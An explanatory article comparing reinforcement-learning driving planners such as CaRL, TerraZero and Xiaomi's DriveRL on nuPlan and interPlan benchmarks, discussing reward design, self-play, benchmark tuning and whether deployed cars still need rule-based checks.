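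A simple reward still involves judgements about risk. Suppose a car has 5% of its route left and can either wait for ever at a junction or take a gap. Waiting earns nothing, getting through earns 5 points and crashing loses 1. Without discounting later rewards, taking the gap scores better on average than waiting if the chance of a crash is below about 83%. A larger crash penalty, T, would discourage this, but *CaRL* keeps T small because an unskilled policy that loses heavily whenever it moves may learn not to drive at all.

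For nuPlan, CaRL was trained on 500 million steps, with a small reward bonus for every moment it survived, because the simulation continues after the car completes its route. Its network has about two million parameters and takes 14 milliseconds per decision, compared with 104 for PDM-Closed.

### Self-play in Gigaflow and TerraZero

In self-play, copies of a policy drive among one another. Training repeats four steps:

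1. The simulator places many vehicles on a map and gives each a destination.
2. Each vehicle gets its own view of the surroundings, and the same network chooses an action for each of them.
3. All the vehicles move, and each receives its own reward.
4. Training makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely, which improves every vehicle at once.

Early in training, the other cars drive badly. As the policy improves, they compete more skillfully for the same gaps, so the traffic gets harder. Every vehicle also responds to the others, which recorded traffic cannot do.

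Gigaflow showed in 2025 that training without human demonstrations can work on a large scale. According to Wu and colleagues, it trained on variations of a few artificial maps, among copies of itself and stationary obstacles. It scored 93.8 on Val14 in reactive traffic, higher than PDM-Closed, without training on any nuPlan drives.

Copies of one policy can develop conventions that nobody else follows. They might all learn that the car nearer a gap goes first, which works until a human driver does something else. TerraZero, published by Wu and colleagues in July 2026, varies how the vehicles drive to prevent this. Its reward adds points for reaching the destination and subtracts them for collisions, leaving the road, discomfort, poor lane position and driving backwards. The simulator draws different reward weights for each vehicle and gives them to the network as input, so one network learns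 to drive both cautiously and in a hurry.

TerraZero also adds scripted road users and obstacles, including parked vehicles, clusters of crashed cars, roadworks, jaywalking pedestrians, and vehicles driven by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) or a planner like PDM-Closed. TerraZero's own planner uses maps from nuPlan but not the human drives recorded there.

The resulting policy scored 94.2 on Val14 and 70.9 on interPlan's 80 scenarios, with no rule-based planner at run time. The interPlan score is far above the 25 achieved by the best purely learned planner that Hallgarten and colleagues originally tested on those scenarios. On a larger interPlan set of 335 scenarios, the policy scored 71.3. Its main weakness there was slow progress, with a progress score of 67 and a collision score of 96.

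Wu and colleagues present TerraZero as the first fully learned policy to reach the top of interPlan, but they don't compare it with RAD, which scores 72, or RAD-LAD, which scores 74. TerraZero's score differs from RAD's by about one scenario, so a learned policy has caught up with the best rule-based planner on this test but has not clearly passed it.

TerraZero's developers also criticise a rule-based rival for needing different numbers of proposals to do its best on each benchmark, 15 on Val14 and 60 on interPlan. TerraZero uses the same trained network on both, but its developers do a milder form of tuning for the test by separately setting, for each benchmark, the reward weights and vehicle characteristics that the network receives as input.

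The policy's results in Singapore are good evidence that it did not simply memorise streets. A version trained only on American cities, where traffic keeps right, scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. A version whose training included Singapore scored 0.748.

### DriveZero's teacher and student

*DriveZero* (2026), by a team at the carmaker Xiaomi EV, trains two policies. The teacher, DriveRL, receives true positions and learns by trial and error. The student receives only camera images and learns to reproduce the teacher's paths.

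DriveRL trained on about 920,000 scenes from nuPlan. In half of the training mixture, the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, and in the other half IDM drove them. Pedestrians always followed the recording. The reward for a step is

reward = penalty for a serious event + bonus for reaching the goal + (product of six quality scores) / 110

The six scores cover safety, road rules and comfort, and each lies between 0 and 1. Because they are multiplied, a very comfortable ride cannot make up for a dangerous one. A serious event, such as a collision, ends the run and cancels the other two terms.

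DriveRL learned no human actions, but human drivers still influenced its training. The goals were points that the recorded driver went on to reach.

The table compares the policies trained by trial and error in nuPlan's reactive traffic.

| Policy | Other vehicles in training | Val14 | Test14-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | IDM | 90.6 | – |
| Gigaflow | Copies of itself | 93.8 | – |
| TerraZero | Copies of itself and scripted vehicles | 94.2 | – |
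| DriveRL | Recorded and IDM | 94.3 | 89.2 |

*DriveZero* lists CaRL's Val14 score as 93.1, while CaRL's own paper reports 90.6, so DriveRL's lead over CaRL is between one and four points. On Test14-hard, DriveRL scores well above the refined Diffusion Planner's 82.0.

Extra computation at run time improved DriveRL's average score slightly. Before acting, DriveRL can sample up to 63 alternatives to its preferred action, simulate each for five steps with a simple traffic forecast, and add the network's estimate of later rewards. It switches only if an alternative is better by a fixed margin. The average score over six tests rose from 93.0 to 93.6, but the score on Test14-hard in reactive traffic did not rise.

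This search is a kind of rule-based check, since it scores simulated outcomes with a hand-written reward. Similar checks raised imitation planners' scores by 10 points or more. They probably add much less to DriveRL, because it was trained entirely to maximise nearly the same score.

*DriveZero* also reports that DriveRL beats the recorded human drivers on every set. On Test14-hard in log replay, DriveRL scored 90.0 and the human paths scored 86.0. But the human score includes errors from nuPlan's controller, which DriveRL bypasses by controlling steering and acceleration directly. Without those errors, the human paths score 91.6, so some or all of DriveRL's four-point lead may come from better control rather than better decisions.

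### Whether these policies settle the argument

The scores show that a policy can drive very well in simulation without copying people and without rules at run time, but not that rules are unnecessary, because engineers wrote the reward. PDM-Closed and DriveRL both optimize a hand-written score based on collisions, road rules and comfort. PDM-Closed scores fifteen paths while driving, using a straight-line forecast of what other actors will do. DriveRL's training applied the score to what the simulated actors actually did and reinforced behavior that scored well. This avoids the forecast's errors but introduces the simulator's.

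Those errors may be large where traffic is unpredictable. TerraZero's jaywalkers cross without stopping, but the pedestrian who exposed the faults in Apollo in tests by Fremont and colleagues hesitated halfway. Wu and colleagues trained a separate policy to act as traffic, and it scored 0.632 on a Waymo test of realism. That is a little more than halfway from the score for vehicles that never move (0.501) to the score for recorded traffic (0.722).

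Policies can also come to depend on the traffic they trained with, as CaRL's drop in performance among SMART vehicles suggested. DriveRL trained partly among IDM vehicles, and its reactive scores also come from tests with them. *DriveZero* reports that self-play brought little benefit on nuPlan, and suggests that the benchmark's IDM traffic does not reward more natural interaction.

TerraZero's interPlan score has a similar limit. The policy had already practised with crashed cars, roadworks and jaywalkers, which are among the situations interPlan contains. Somebody had to think of those situations and write code to produce them, just as somebody had to think of lane changes for RAD. Self-play saves the engineer from specifying the response, which helps when the right response depends on many details, but it offers no obvious protection against a situation nobody thought of. Fail2Drive's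 altered routes, which were kept out of training, would test that protection better.

Gong and colleagues also object that driving rewards are sparse and combine several aims, which makes learning by exploration resource-intensive or unstable. The recent results weaken the objection about instability, at least for fast simulators. DriveRL finished training in about 21 hours, though it needed 96 graphics processors.

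Unlike DriveZero's student, CaRL, TerraZero and DriveRL receive true positions and maps from the simulator. On NAVSIM, which scores one short plan at a time, the student scored 94.8, the same as the human driver and one point below its teacher. A version with additional simulated training data reached 95.3. That version scored 46.6 in HUGSIM, where the car's decisions affect the situations it faces next. The best textbook planner in Look's experiment scored 41.8 using UniAD's older perception. This is only a rough comparison, because the two results come from different versions of the simulator, and UniAD's own score varies between 25.7 and 34.5 across versions. Still, it suggests that near-perfect scores with true positions are weak evidence of how well a policy drives from cameras.

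There is even less evidence from real roads. *CaRL* leaves transfer to real cars for future work, and Wu and colleagues call the difference between simulated and physical vehicles an open challenge.

### What developers of deployed cars say

Xiaomi's team says it uses the self-play version of DriveRL for real-world deployment because recorded and rule-based vehicles do not respond to the car as real drivers do. This statement is about training and leaves open whether the production car also checks the policy's output with written rules.

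Waymo says it uses a separate onboard layer to verify learned paths, and it objects to "pure" end-to-end systems. Aurora says its system ranks many proposed behaviours before the car follows one. These statements are better evidence of what the companies build than of which design is safest.

Waymo's school-bus recall shows how a change in one part of the software can make another part harmful, even if each works as intended. The rules in a hybrid system therefore need retesting whenever the learned part changes, even if nobody has edited them.

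Developers could show how much the learned policy and the onboard check each contribute by publishing how often the check rejects a learned path. Replaying those moments in simulation without the check would show how many of the rejected paths would have led to a collision, and how often the car braked or swerved unnecessarily.
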